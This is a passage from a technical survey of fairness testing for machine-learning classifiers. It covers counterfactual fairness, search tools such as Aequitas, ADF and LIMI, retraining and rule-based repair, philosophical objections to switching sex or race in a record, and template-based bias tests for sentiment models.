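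Kusner and colleagues also prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. Setting a new value for the attribute in the second step changes none of those variables, so it cannot change a prediction computed from them. In the loan example, the lender could use age, b₁ and b₂. *Counterfactual Fairness* applies this idea to predicting first-year grades in a dataset of American law students, using a causal diagram in which race and sex affect undergraduate grades and entrance exam scores. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) revisits the example and describes one way to satisfy the criterion, which is to assume a deterministic model and give the predictor only the inferred background variables. An unaware predictor would instead use the exam scores and undergraduate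 grades directly.

Counterfactual fairness can rule out even a perfect prediction. Suppose prejudiced employers turn women away, and some of these women then default on loans because they have no job. A lender that knew exactly who would default would violate the criterion by acting on that knowledge, because some of the women would have repaid had they been men. Kusner and colleagues accept this result because they do not want a lender to pass on the harm people suffer for things outside their control. A lender might answer that it didn't cause the prejudice and will still lose the money. Variants of the criterion allow a model to use some effects of the attribute and not others, but then somebody has to decide which effects are acceptable.

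The other difficulty is that the result can be wrong if the causal model is wrong. In the example, the applicant's income as a man is $48,000 plus $2,000 for every year that being a man adds to time in the job. If being a man adds two years, he gets the loan. If it adds only half a year, he earns $49,000 and the lender refuses both versions, so the test finds no violation. The test would also miss the violation if the model left out the arrow from years in the job to income. Even with the right equations, several sets of background values may fit one record, and a tester may then have to compare the applicant with a range of counterfactual records. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) allows for several sets of values in its first step.

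To reduce the number of assumptions, *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proposes a Standard Fairness Model, a simplified template for stating them. Requiring equal rates across groups does not remove the need for these assumptions, because the same work shows that training a model to meet that requirement is almost never enough to make it fair by causal measures.

### The husband who should become a wife

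Few testers have a causal model of their applicants, so it matters in practice how often the strict change gives the wrong answer. Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this on the Adult dataset in *FairLay-ML*, which presents a visual debugging tool of the same name. The tool trains several models with different balances of accuracy and fairness, generates test cases in the same way as Themis, and shows which features contributed to each prediction. A user can pick a test case, edit any feature and see how the prediction changes.

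One of their test cases is a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship is "husband". The model predicts that he earns more than $50,000. When the tester changes only his sex to female, the prediction drops to less than $50,000, which the strict test counts as a violation. When the tester also changes "husband" to "wife", the prediction goes back to more than $50,000. The model had reacted to the combination of "female" and "husband", which makes little sense.

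Yu and colleagues picked 100 generated test cases at random, adjusted the related features by hand where they thought it necessary, and compared the results with those of the strict test. They report a false positive rate of 20.4% (violations that disappear after the adjustment) and a false negative rate of 27.5% (cases that pass the strict test but show a difference once the related features change too).

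With 100 cases, these percentages fit only one set of counts. In 49 cases there was no difference after adjustment, and the strict test wrongly reported a violation in 10 of them. In the other 51 there was a difference, and the strict test missed 14. It therefore reported 47 violations, and the adjusted test reported 51. The adjustment barely changed the overall rate, but it reversed the verdict in 24 cases. So the strict test may give a tolerable estimate of how often a model discriminates even when it is a poor guide to which records to investigate.

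Because the samples are small, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 34%, and the false negative rate from about 17% to 41%. Both rates also depend on treating the researchers' own adjustments as correct, and other people might have adjusted the records differently.

A class exercise in the same study suggests that they would. Yu and colleagues gave 17 students a record for which the model made a favourable prediction, and changed the sex from male to female. They could then edit up to seven features to find a realistic woman, similar to the original man, for whom the prediction was unfavourable. Nine students succeeded, with between two and seven changes. The students then reviewed one another's work. They judged the new record realistic in all twelve reviews, but in six they said it was no longer close to the original, for instance because a student had changed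 the level of education.

The students disagreed about how the record could change. Some thought that a separated person could still be a husband or wife. Others thought that changing the country of origin made the record too different. Most tried changing the person's race to Black, which defeats the purpose of a test for sex discrimination, because a different prediction could then be due to race. Since the students were looking for unfavourable predictions, their success rate doesn't measure how often the model discriminates. But their answers show that people looking at the same data can interpret "the same person, but female" as different records.

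### Loosening the strict change automatically

Other tools automatically change more than the protected attribute. They mostly do this to find violations faster, and they still count violations by the strict definition.

Tao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RULER*, describe a method for repairing neural networks. Earlier generators could turn a 50-year-old loan applicant into a ten-year-old. Before retraining, these tools relabelled such records by a majority vote of models trained without the protected attribute, and the vote might reasonably refuse the child a loan. Tao and colleagues found that, for two of these tools, the vote differed from the original label for more than 40% of the records. They concluded that these records were not real cases of discrimination, and that training on them could hardly make a model fairer. RULER stores every feature as a whole number and uses the network's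 gradient, which shows how the error changes with each input, to push all the features in the direction most likely to change the prediction. Protected attributes may take any valid value, but every other feature must stay within one step of its original value. The search stops when the prediction changes or after ten rounds. RULER then adds the new record to the training data with the original record's label, so that the network learns to treat the two alike.

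The method assumes only that small changes to the other features should not matter, and it needs no causal knowledge. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by American defendants, the original record describes a white man aged 25 to 45 with five prior offences. The new record describes a Black man over 45 with four prior offences and slightly less time in jail. The network rates only the second man as high-risk, which is hard to justify given his shorter criminal history.

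However, a step can be large. RULER's age codes for COMPAS are 0 for people aged 25 to 45, 1 for those over 45 and 2 for those under 25, so a defendant can go from over 45 to under 25 in one step. Features such as relationship have no natural order, so whether "husband" and "wife" are one step apart depends on an arbitrary numbering of the categories. It is also hard to tell what caused a changed prediction, because RULER altered about half of the unprotected features in a record on average.

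Tao and colleagues avoid that last problem in their evaluation by counting only strict violations among random inputs. On Adult, RULER reduced the violation rate from 11.8% to 0.5% for age and from 3.8% to 0.07% for sex, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. These are good results for the invariance relation, but they don't show whether the repaired network treats wives like husbands.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses causal information to decide where to search. Its framework, CausalFT, works with existing test generators. It learns a causal graph from the training data with the LiNGAM algorithm, which assumes that causes have linear effects and that the random variation is not normally distributed. CausalFT then finds the features that the protected attribute directly affects and selects the one with the largest estimated causal effect. In a law school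 dataset, the feature selected for race is the entrance exam score.

CausalFT then treats both the protected attribute and the selected feature as protected. The two records in a pair may differ in either, while the generator varies everything else. For each pair that differs in more than the protected attribute, a final repair step searches the original test data for a partner that differs only in that attribute, and discards the record if it finds none. CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 combinations of dataset, attribute, model, generator and fairness measure, but the gains were often modest. For sex on Adult, with one of the neural networks, it raised the share of discriminatory instances among one generator's tests from 27.2% to 28.4%, but lowered another's from 26.7% to 24.9%.

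The learned graph is useful for searching but would be unsafe as a basis for counterfactuals. Du and Chen resampled the data 1,000 times and found that the resulting graphs differed by only 1.6 arrows on average, which shows that the algorithm is consistent but not that the arrows are right. In their graph for Adult, age affects marital status, and marital status affects gender. If we recomputed a record from this graph, changing marital status could change the person's gender, but changing gender would not change marital status. CausalFT can tolerate such errors because a bad graph only makes its search less efficient, and the repair step restores the strict comparison.

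CF-CLOT, the method Fu, Ding and colleagues present in *Testing for Causal Fairness* (2025), does not use a graph. It changes or removes only the protected attribute, holds the other features fixed, and compares the distribution of the model's outputs before and after. It summarises the difference as a number between 0 and 1 and tests whether this exceeds a tolerance ε. Fu and colleagues include a tolerance because a test for exact equality would fail a model that gave men an average score of 73% and women 73.5%. They suggest setting ε to zero for race, up to 0.1 for gender and above 0.1 for age, which are value judgements that a tester would need to defend.

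Instead of using a causal graph, CF-CLOT assumes that the intervention does not disturb the distributions being compared, that the choice of intervention does not depend on the attributes under test, and that every record could receive either value. On two datasets it performed slightly worse than a method that builds a causal graph, but Fu and colleagues conclude that both methods detected the same unfair attributes.

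CF-CLOT changes a person's sex but leaves "husband" unchanged, despite the word "counterfactual" in its name. Comparing whole distributions also brings back a problem that the causal score was meant to solve. For the earlier model that approved high-earning men and low-earning women, changing everyone's sex reverses every decision but leaves the number of approvals the same, so the measured difference is zero.

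The methods differ mainly in what the tester has to know:

| Method | What changes along with the protected attribute | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | Nothing | None |
| FairLay-ML, edited by hand | Whatever the tester thinks should follow | The tester's judgement |
| RULER | Other features, by at most one step, during the search | None |
| CausalFT | One related feature, during the search | A graph learned from data |
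| CF-CLOT | Nothing | Three assumptions, but no graph |
| Counterfactual fairness | Everything the attribute causes | A causal graph with equations and background variables |

### Can anyone switch sex and keep the rest?

Lily Hu, a philosopher and applied mathematician, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, object to the whole idea of switching sex or race while other things stay fixed. Their argument in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) runs roughly as follows:

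1. A causal diagram shows sex as one item and its supposed effects, such as career goals, as others. To compute counterfactuals, an analyst has to assume modularity, which means that it is possible to alter one part of the diagram while the others keep working as before.
2. Many of these supposed effects are not effects. They are part of what being a woman or a man consists in as a social status.
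3. Changing something that makes up a category changes the category, so its meaning and its influence on other things may not stay as they were.
4. Modularity therefore fails for sex, and the calculation does not isolate an effect of "sex on its own".
5. What makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong is the social meaning of sex. A comparison that removes this meaning cannot settle whether a practice is discriminatory.

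Their main example is religion. Believing in the resurrection and attending Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, and don't seem to be effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. If all Catholics started attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead, a modular diagram would imply that "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects, which is implausible.

They illustrate the last premise with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind. But earlobes have no social significance, so this is not the kind of wrong that anti-discrimination law exists to prevent. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become that kind of wrong, and the steering would be part of what it meant to have attached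 earlobes.

The argument matters most for attempts to separate direct from indirect effects. In the 1970s, the graduate school at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, and arose overall because women applied more often to competitive ones. An analyst might hold the choice of department fixed and ask whether sex still affects admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, and part of the problem. In their view, knowing how the university would treat women without that association does not show whether it discriminates in the actual world.

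The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is much more convincing for some features than for others. "Husband" means a married man, so sex does not cause a person to be a husband rather than a wife, and changing the word along with the sex only keeps the record consistent. A difference of two years in the same job looks more like an ordinary effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't offer a general test for distinguishing the two, and they explicitly leave the full defence of their view of social categories to other work.

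Defenders of causal models, including Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour, reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it, so the practical difficulty of changing a person's sex is irrelevant. This does not answer the objection, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that practical difficulty is not the issue. They say the problem is knowing what the changed object would be, and compare it to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and then asking about the properties of water.

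A better reply for software testing is that the tester changes the recorded attribute and does not claim to change the person. A loan program receives sex in one field and income in another, and anyone can change one without the other. Modularity holds for these fields because programmers built the input that way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe one such intervention as requiring all applicants to report the same sex on a form. They also grant that an experimenter could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the decision. Editing one record also leaves the social meaning of sex unchanged, and the trained model is the same in both runs.

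This defence works, but it supports only the narrow conclusion that the program's decision depends on what the sex field contains, given the rest of the record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept that and still deny that the test measures the effect of being a woman. A model that ignores the sex field but penalises wives passes the strict test, although on their view it acts on part of what sex means. The defence is also weaker when the signal is something like a name, which may suggest social class as well as race.

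Counterfactual fairness can't use this defence, because its third step estimates how long a woman would have stayed in her job had she been a man, which is a claim about people. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that such claims depend on a theory of what race or gender is and on a standard for which imagined situations are similar enough to the real one. Different standards can make the same counterfactual true or false, which is more or less what happened among the 17 students. They don't think criticising the manipulation of social categories is enough, since medical researchers use sex and race in ways that many people accept, such as in screening for prostate cancer. They ask developers to state their choices and value judgements openly. For the loan applicant, that would mean publishing the assumption that being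 a man adds two years in the job, so that people who disagree can change the number and see whether she still gets a different decision.

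## Searching for discriminatory inputs

A developer who wants to repair a model needs discriminatory instances to study or to add to the training data. When these are rare, the random sampling that Themis uses finds them slowly.

An invented loan model shows why. It calculates

score = 0.1 × hours + 0.5 × male − 4.3

and approves the loan when the score is zero or above. Hours is the applicant's weekly working time, from 1 to 100, and male is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman.

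| Weekly hours | Man's score | Woman's score | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | −0.1 | −0.6 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 38 | 0.0 | −0.5 | Approve | Refuse |
| 42 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Approve | Refuse |
| 43 | 0.5 | 0.0 | Approve | Approve |

Sex changes the decision only for people who work 38 to 42 hours, which is 5 of the 100 possible values. A tester who picks the hours at random finds a discriminatory instance once in 20 tries on average. Each try takes two runs, so finding 100 instances takes about 4,000 runs. Most of these runs test people such as a 70-hour worker, whom the model easily approves regardless of sex.

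The five values lie side by side at the decision boundary, where the model switches from refusing to approving. Being male adds 0.5 to the score, so it can change the decision only if the rest of the score is at most 0.5 below zero. This suggests searching near discriminatory instances that have already been found. If a tester picks one of the five values at random and changes the hours by one, up or down, the result is another discriminatory instance 80% of the time, compared with 5% for a random draw.

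### Aequitas

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, turned this idea into a tool called Aequitas, which searches in two phases. The global search draws random inputs, tries every value of the protected attribute on each, and keeps the discriminatory instances. The local search starts from each of these instances, adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from an unprotected feature, tests the new record and continues from there. Udeshi and colleagues expect this to work because most models give similar outputs for similar inputs. If two records that differ only in the protected attribute get different decisions, those decisions should usually still differ after a small change to both records.

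The local search has three versions. The random version picks features and directions with equal probability. The semi-directed version learns which direction works for each feature. For example, it raises the probability of adding 1 to the hours if doing so produces a discriminatory instance, and lowers it otherwise. The fully directed version also picks a feature more often after changes to it have succeeded. In the experiments, each success or failure changed a probability by only 0.001.

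The method depends on the global search finding a discriminatory input to start from. A sample of 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly include one if 1% of all inputs are discriminatory, but there is a 37% chance that it will include none if only 0.1% are.

Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory.

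| Classifier | Random testing | Aequitas, fully directed |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% |
| Random forest and decision tree combined | 8.23% | 37.90% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 70%" comes from the first row. For the ordinary support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, nearly 99% of the inputs were still not discriminatory. But Aequitas was much faster than random testing, taking 208 seconds to generate 10,000 discriminatory instances for the neural network, compared with 6,157 seconds for random testing.

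### Using what the model reveals

Aequitas learns one set of probabilities for the whole input space, although a feature that matters for one applicant may not matter for another. Its successors adapt the search to each input.

SG (Symbolic Generation), by Aggarwal and colleagues, first approximates the model around an input with a small decision tree. It builds the tree from samples generated by LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "works more than 45 hours". SG reverses one of these conditions and uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to generate a record that follows the new path. In the loan example, this might be an applicant who works 42 hours. The method is systematic, but building trees and solving constraints takes time, and a poor approximation misdirects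 the search.

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) replaces the tree with the gradients of a neural network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, describe the following steps for tables. The first six make up the global search:

1. Group the original records into clusters of similar ones, and take a starting record x from each cluster in turn.
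2. Try every other value of the protected attribute. If any of them changes the decision, save x as a discriminatory instance and go to the next starting record.
3. Otherwise, choose the version x′ whose output differs most from that of x.
4. Calculate the gradient of the network's error for both records, which gives a direction for each feature.
5. Find the unprotected features for which both gradients point the same way, and move each of these one step in that direction. Both records get the same change, so they still differ only in the protected attribute.
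6. Replace any value outside its permitted range with the nearest permitted one, and go back to step 2. Give up after ten rounds.

The local search then starts from each discriminatory instance found:

7. Find a version x′ that gets the opposite decision, and calculate both gradients again.
8. For each unprotected feature, add the absolute values of the two gradients, and make the probability of choosing the feature proportional to 1 divided by this sum.
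9. Choose a feature using these probabilities, and move it one step up or down at random, within its permitted range.
10. Save the new record if it is discriminatory, and repeat from step 7. The experiments allowed 1,000 tries for each starting instance.

The two phases use the gradients in opposite ways. The global search uses them to change the network's output so that one record in the pair crosses the decision boundary. Once the two decisions differ, the local search is meant to keep them different, so it gives priority to features that barely affect the output.

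In the loan example, a global search that starts from a refused applicant working 30 hours would raise the hours by one each round and reach a discriminatory instance at 38, after eight rounds. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Adult in which one round was enough. The search started from the record of a man who worked 40 hours a week and changed five of his features, including his hours, which rose to 41. The local search then had a 61% chance of changing the hours next. Changing them back to 40 gave a second discriminatory instance, almost identical to the first.

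Later tools mostly make these phases faster. EIDIG adds momentum to the global search, so each step also uses earlier gradients, and it calculates gradients less often in the local search. NeuronFair calculates gradients only for the neurons it identifies as biased. ExpGA does not use gradients, so it also works on other kinds of model. It finds promising starting records with an explanation method, then produces new ones with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters successful records.

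*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) improves the starting records instead. Its method, I&D, trains a second model on the same data with the protected attribute changed, for example with every man recorded as a woman and every woman as a man. A record on which the two models disagree is a good candidate for a discriminatory instance. I&D then groups the instances it finds by how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and picks from every group to keep the selection varied. Adding I&D to Aequitas, SG, ADF and EIDIG raised the average number of discriminatory instances found from 1,803 to 3,038.

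### How the tools compare

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas on six-layer neural networks trained on Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing, a dataset about whether a Portuguese bank's customers would open a term deposit. On average, 41% of ADF's distinct inputs were discriminatory, compared with 18% of Aequitas's. With sex as the protected attribute on Adult, the figures were 18% and 9%. To generate 1,000 discriminatory inputs in that setting, ADF took 79 seconds, Aequitas 158 and SG 2,128.

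In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared seven tools, including their own, LIMI. The table shows the results on the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, again using a six-layer neural network and allowing each tool at most an hour. Naturalness measures how closely the instances resemble the original data, where 100% is the closest.

| Tool | What guides the search | Instances found | Per second | Naturalness |
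|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Earlier successes | 3,484 | 1.1 | 51% |
| SG | An approximate decision tree | 1,806 | 0.5 | 43% |
| ADF | Gradients | 11,540 | 3.2 | 64% |
| EIDIG | Gradients, calculated less often | 12,503 | 3.5 | 63% |
| NeuronFair | Gradients of selected neurons | 12,791 | 3.6 | 64% |
| ExpGA | Explanations and a genetic algorithm | 40,877 | 39.1 | 41% |
| LIMI | A generative model | 86,065 | 41.7 | 81% |

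LIMI's lead is much smaller on random forests, where ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair cannot run because a forest has no gradients. On a random forest trained on medical survey data, LIMI found 3,958 discriminatory instances and SG found 3,865.

The two comparisons of ADF and SG gave conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found that ADF generated 6.5 times as many instances as SG in the same time and outperformed it on every dataset and attribute. Xiao and colleagues found that SG beat ADF in five of the seven combinations of dataset and attribute, including Bank Marketing, where SG found 9,276 instances and ADF found 3,979. One likely reason for the conflict is that Zhang and colleagues had no access to the original SG code and wrote their own version. Speeds from different papers are also not comparable. With sex as the protected attribute on the Adult dataset, ADF generated about 13 instances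 a second in one study and 3 in the other.

### What the counts mean

Finding more discriminatory instances does not show that a model is more biased. Suppose the loan model also receives the applicant's bank branch, which has 200 possible values, and ignores it. The number of discriminatory combinations rises from 5 to 1,000, but every applicant gets the same decision as before and the model's causal discrimination score stays at 5%. A local search like ADF's would change the branch often because the model ignores it, and would count every new branch as another instance.

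Zhang and colleagues estimated that 10.9% of random inputs violated fairness for age on Adult, and 4.6% on Bank Marketing. With the same number of starting records, ADF found 256,980 instances on Adult and 364,758 on Bank Marketing, about 40% more for the model with less than half the violation rate. Most of these instances came from the local search. On Adult, the global search found only 658, or about one for every 390 in the final count.

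The share of generated inputs that are discriminatory is a misleading measure of bias because it reflects how well the search worked. For a support vector machine designed to be fair, 70% of the inputs Aequitas generated were discriminatory, but its developers, Udeshi and colleagues, estimated that only 3.9% of random inputs were.

Some counts also include duplicates. Udeshi and colleagues gave the number of possible inputs as about a million, so only about 39,000 could be discriminatory for this classifier. The reported count for Aequitas was about 251,000, so either many of those were duplicates or the input space was larger than stated. Zhang and colleagues noted that Aequitas often generated duplicates, and removed them before counting.

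### Keeping the inputs realistic

A search that follows the decision boundary may also produce inputs that don't resemble real people. Like Tao and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues object that these tools can produce ten-year-old borrowers. ADF checks that each value is within its permitted range, which rules out an age of −3 but not an impossible combination of values.

The range check can itself create odd records. In the worked example from Adult, the man's country of birth was missing, which the dataset records as 100. ADF reduced this to 99. The real countries have codes of 39 or lower, so the range check then changed 99 to 39, which replaced an unknown country with whichever one had the highest code.

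LIMI (Latent Imitator) tries to avoid such records by searching inside a generative model, which learns to produce new records resembling the original data. The generative model is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial records while another tries to tell them from real ones. After training, the first network can turn a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a plausible person. LIMI then works as follows:

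1. Generate a million records from random latent vectors, and run the model under test on all of them.
2. Keep the records that the model classifies with a confidence of at least 0.7, and balance the two classes.
3. Fit a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, that separates the latent vectors z of approved people from those of refused people.
4. Move each random latent vector straight to this boundary. With w and b scaled so that w has length 1, the new point is z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.
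5. Take two more points, one on each side of the boundary, at z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w, because the model's real boundary is unlikely to be exactly flat.
6. Turn the three points into records, change the protected attribute in each, and save the first record whose decision changes.

LIMI is fast because step 4 replaces a many-round search with a single calculation. It needs only the tested model's outputs, not its gradients, but the user must first train the generative model, which took 13 minutes on average. Xiao and colleagues checked that the boundary matters by replacing it with a random one. On Adult, the average number of discriminatory instances found fell from 56,637 to 8,418.

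They measured naturalness by averaging two scores between 0 and 1. The first compares each column of the generated records with the same column in the original data. For numbers such as age, it uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and for categories such as occupation, it uses the differences in each category's frequency. The second score compares relationships between pairs of columns, such as the correlation between age and hours.

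Xiao and colleagues report that, on average across their experiments, LIMI generated 9.42 times as many instances as the other tools and was 8.71 times as fast. Its naturalness score was 19.65 percentage points higher, based on averages on neural networks of 81.3% for LIMI and 61.6% for the other six tools.

This measure has two weaknesses. It scores a whole set of records, so the average can be high even if some records describe impossible people. It also compares the discriminatory instances with everyone in the data, although the people a model discriminates against may be unusual. In the loan example, the real discriminatory instances all have hours from 38 to 42. If real applicants' hours were spread evenly from 1 to 100, a tool that found exactly these instances would score only 0.42 on that column, and its results would look unnatural.

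### Retraining on the instances

The usual way to repair a model is to add discriminatory instances to the training data and retrain it, but each added record needs a label, and a fairness violation does not show which label is right. Suppose a search finds that the loan model refuses a woman who works 40 hours but would approve an otherwise identical man. Adding her record with the label "approve" pushes the model towards a lower threshold for women, while the label "refuse" reinforces its current behaviour.

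Udeshi and colleagues suggest labelling inputs by a majority vote among several classifiers, but treat labelling as a separate problem. If the classifiers were all trained on the same biased decisions, they may all refuse her.

Aequitas adds the instances to the training data in growing portions. It starts with a random amount between 1% and 2% of the size of the training data, then tries between 2% and 4%, and so on. After each retraining, it estimates the share of discriminatory instances among random inputs and stops as soon as the estimate no longer falls. Udeshi and colleagues say the procedure guarantees an improvement, which is true of the estimate because Aequitas discards any model that doesn't improve it.

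The share of discriminatory inputs fell by 43.2% on average and by up to 94%. The 94% drop was for the decision tree, which had little discrimination to remove, since its share was only 0.48% to begin with and fell to 0.027%. The random forest had far more, and its share fell only from 8.84% to 6.68%. The ordinary support vector machine appears to have improved by 64%, but the estimates are so uncertain that the true improvement could be close to zero.

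If the inputs used to measure the improvement come from the same generator as the training examples, the model may have learned only to handle the kinds of inputs that generator produces. The random inputs in the Aequitas experiments avoid this problem, but few of them resemble real applicants. Zhang and colleagues also used random inputs for tabular data, and found that retraining on ADF's instances reduced violations by 57.2% on average. Because random words do not make sentences, they used new instances from ADF itself for text.

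Xiao and colleagues found that retraining on LIMI's instances reduced violations by 45.67% on random inputs and by 32.81% on the original records, which is good evidence that the benefit extends to realistic people. For race in the Adult dataset, the share of discriminatory instances fell from 7.1% to 2.5% among random inputs and from 16.3% to 8.6% among the original records, while accuracy fell from 88.2% to 87.0%. Before retraining, the network trained on this data was more than twice as likely to discriminate on a real record as on a random one, so testing only random inputs would have understated the problem. Retraining did little for group fairness, narrowing the gap between groups' rates of favourable decisions by only 2 percentage points on average.

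More recent results are less encouraging. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) retrained 12 neural networks for the Adult dataset on instances from Themis, ExpGA and LIMI. With Themis's instances, the number of discriminatory instances rose for seven networks. With ExpGA's, it rose for three, in one case by 50%. With LIMI's, it fell for all 12, but three networks became useless, in effect predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. Their accuracy was 76%, but their F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies the positive class, was 0.00.

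The paper lists about 11,200 discriminatory instances for each of those three networks, which should have none because they give everyone the same answer. The other counts after retraining may therefore also be unreliable, but the accuracy and F1 scores still show that retraining can ruin a model.

### Rules instead of retraining

Akash and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and withholding some of its decisions. Their tool, REMI, takes discriminatory instances found by another tool and, unlike the strict test, also adjusts dependent features such as "husband". It then trains a decision tree to predict whether a record and its changed version will get different decisions, and turns the branches into rules. For the loan model, the rule would be "works 38 to 42 hours". When a new applicant matches the rule, the system sends the case to a person to decide.

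In one test, REMI examined a small program that predicts reoffending and treats some young defendants differently by sex. It found that all 206 discriminatory instances involved defendants aged 20 or under with at most three prior offences. A developer can correct the program more easily from a single rule like this than from a list of 206 records.

The rules also withhold decisions that were not discriminatory. On the first of the 12 Adult networks, using Themis's instances, they blocked 3,062 discriminatory decisions and 1,323 non-discriminatory ones. For a hiring program, they cut the number of discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2 but blocked 2,670 non-discriminatory decisions. The method also depends on the search, because REMI has no rules for regions where the search tool found no discriminatory instances. The person who takes over a withheld case may also discriminate.

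REMI's reported percentage reductions also depend heavily on the starting count. For the first network, the number of instances fell by 43% with Themis, 84% with ExpGA and about 88% with LIMI, but between 4,111 and 4,294 remained each time. The percentages differ because Themis started with 7,173 instances and LIMI with 38,049.

### Using the tools in practice

The methods a team can use depend first on its access to the model. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair need gradients, so an outside auditor who can only submit applications and see decisions cannot run them. Aequitas, SG and ExpGA need only the model's outputs, as does LIMI once someone has trained its generative model on suitable data. Retraining the tested model requires the original training data and control over the training process.

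Users of Aequitas also need some trial and error to choose how much each success or failure changes the probabilities. If the change is too large, the search can miss whole regions, and if it is too small, the search is hardly better than random. Udeshi and colleagues tried several values before their results settled.

Published comparisons may not predict how well a tool works on a particular team's model. *Contexts Matter* (Du and Chen, 2024) reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing and found that 41 tested their tools under a single set of assumptions about the model's settings and data. Usually they assumed that engineers had already tuned the settings for accuracy and removed bias from the data. Both jobs take a lot of work, and a team in a hurry to release a product may well test before finishing them.

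Du and Chen ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 datasets, varying the network's settings, the mix of people in the data and the labels in ten ways each. They compared the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory with the share under ideal conditions. With untuned settings, the share was higher than under ideal conditions in only 15 of 36 combinations of tool and dataset, compared with 22 for an unbalanced mix of people and 23 for biased labels. A lower share could mean that a network discriminates less or only that it is harder to search, so a team could mistake a badly tuned network for a fair one.

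The tools' ranking can also change. Du and Chen also ranked them by how thoroughly and variedly their inputs exercised the network, and on a dataset about diabetes patients, Aequitas came first under ideal conditions but last with untuned settings. A team choosing between these tools would do better to try several on its own model than to rely on a published ranking.

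## Changing the group in a text and nothing else

A tester can change the sex in a loan record by overwriting one field, but a film review has no such field. If the review describes a man called Jake, it indicates his sex through his name, every "he" and "his" that refers to him, and perhaps a phrase such as "that guy". If the tester changes only the name to Julia, the pronouns no longer match it, as in "Julia risks his life". Zhang and colleagues point out that Themis and Aequitas can pick a new value for each column of a table independently, because the columns are fairly independent of one another. Each word in a text depends on the words around it, so the same approach would rarely produce a valid sentence.

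Most of the tools below test sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a text's tone as positive or negative. The invariance relation is easy to defend for this task, because an angry sentence is just as angry whether it is about a man or a woman. The hard part is producing two texts that differ only in the group they mention.

### Templates and grammars

The simplest way to change only the group is to write sentences with gaps and fill them in. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad did this for the Equity Evaluation Corpus (2018), which contains 8,640 sentences made from 11 templates. According to *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021), seven templates have a gap for a person and a gap for an emotion, as in "PERSON feels EMOTION". The first gap can be filled in 60 ways, including typical African American and European American first names and phrases such as "my daughter" and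 "my son". The second takes one of 20 words for anger, fear, joy or sadness, so each of these templates gives 1,200 sentences. The other four templates, such as "I saw PERSON in the market", express no emotion and give 60 sentences each.

CheckList, a 2020 toolkit by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language software, also uses templates, such as "I am a PROTECTED NOUN", which becomes "I am a gay student" or "I am an Asian nurse". According to *BiasRV* (Yang, Asyrofi and Lo, 2021), CheckList exposed a sentiment model, based on Google's language model BERT, that always labelled the sentence negative when it contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it contained "Asian" or "straight".

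Templates give the tester full control over what changes, but they cover very few kinds of sentence. *ASTRAEA*, by Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, instead uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of parts. One rule might allow the subject to be a name, an occupation or a religious description, and another might list the occupations. ASTRAEA builds a sentence by choosing at random among the options the rules allow, then replaces the sensitive word with an alternative from the same list. Google's sentiment service scored one generated sentence, "The CEO feels enraged", at −0.7 and its pair, "The cleaner feels enraged", at +0.6. A graduate student wrote the initial grammar in 30 to 45 minutes, and it can generate about 139,500 sentences.

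ASTRAEA then calculates how often each word appeared in a violation, and in a second phase it picks words in proportion to these error rates. This multiplied the rate of violations by 1.6. Across 18 language systems, ASTRAEA ran about 573,000 tests and found about 102,000 violations, or 18%. As with Aequitas, this percentage does not estimate how often the systems discriminate.

The error rates also help with diagnosis. ASTRAEA looks for words whose error rate is unusually far from the median for their list, using the index

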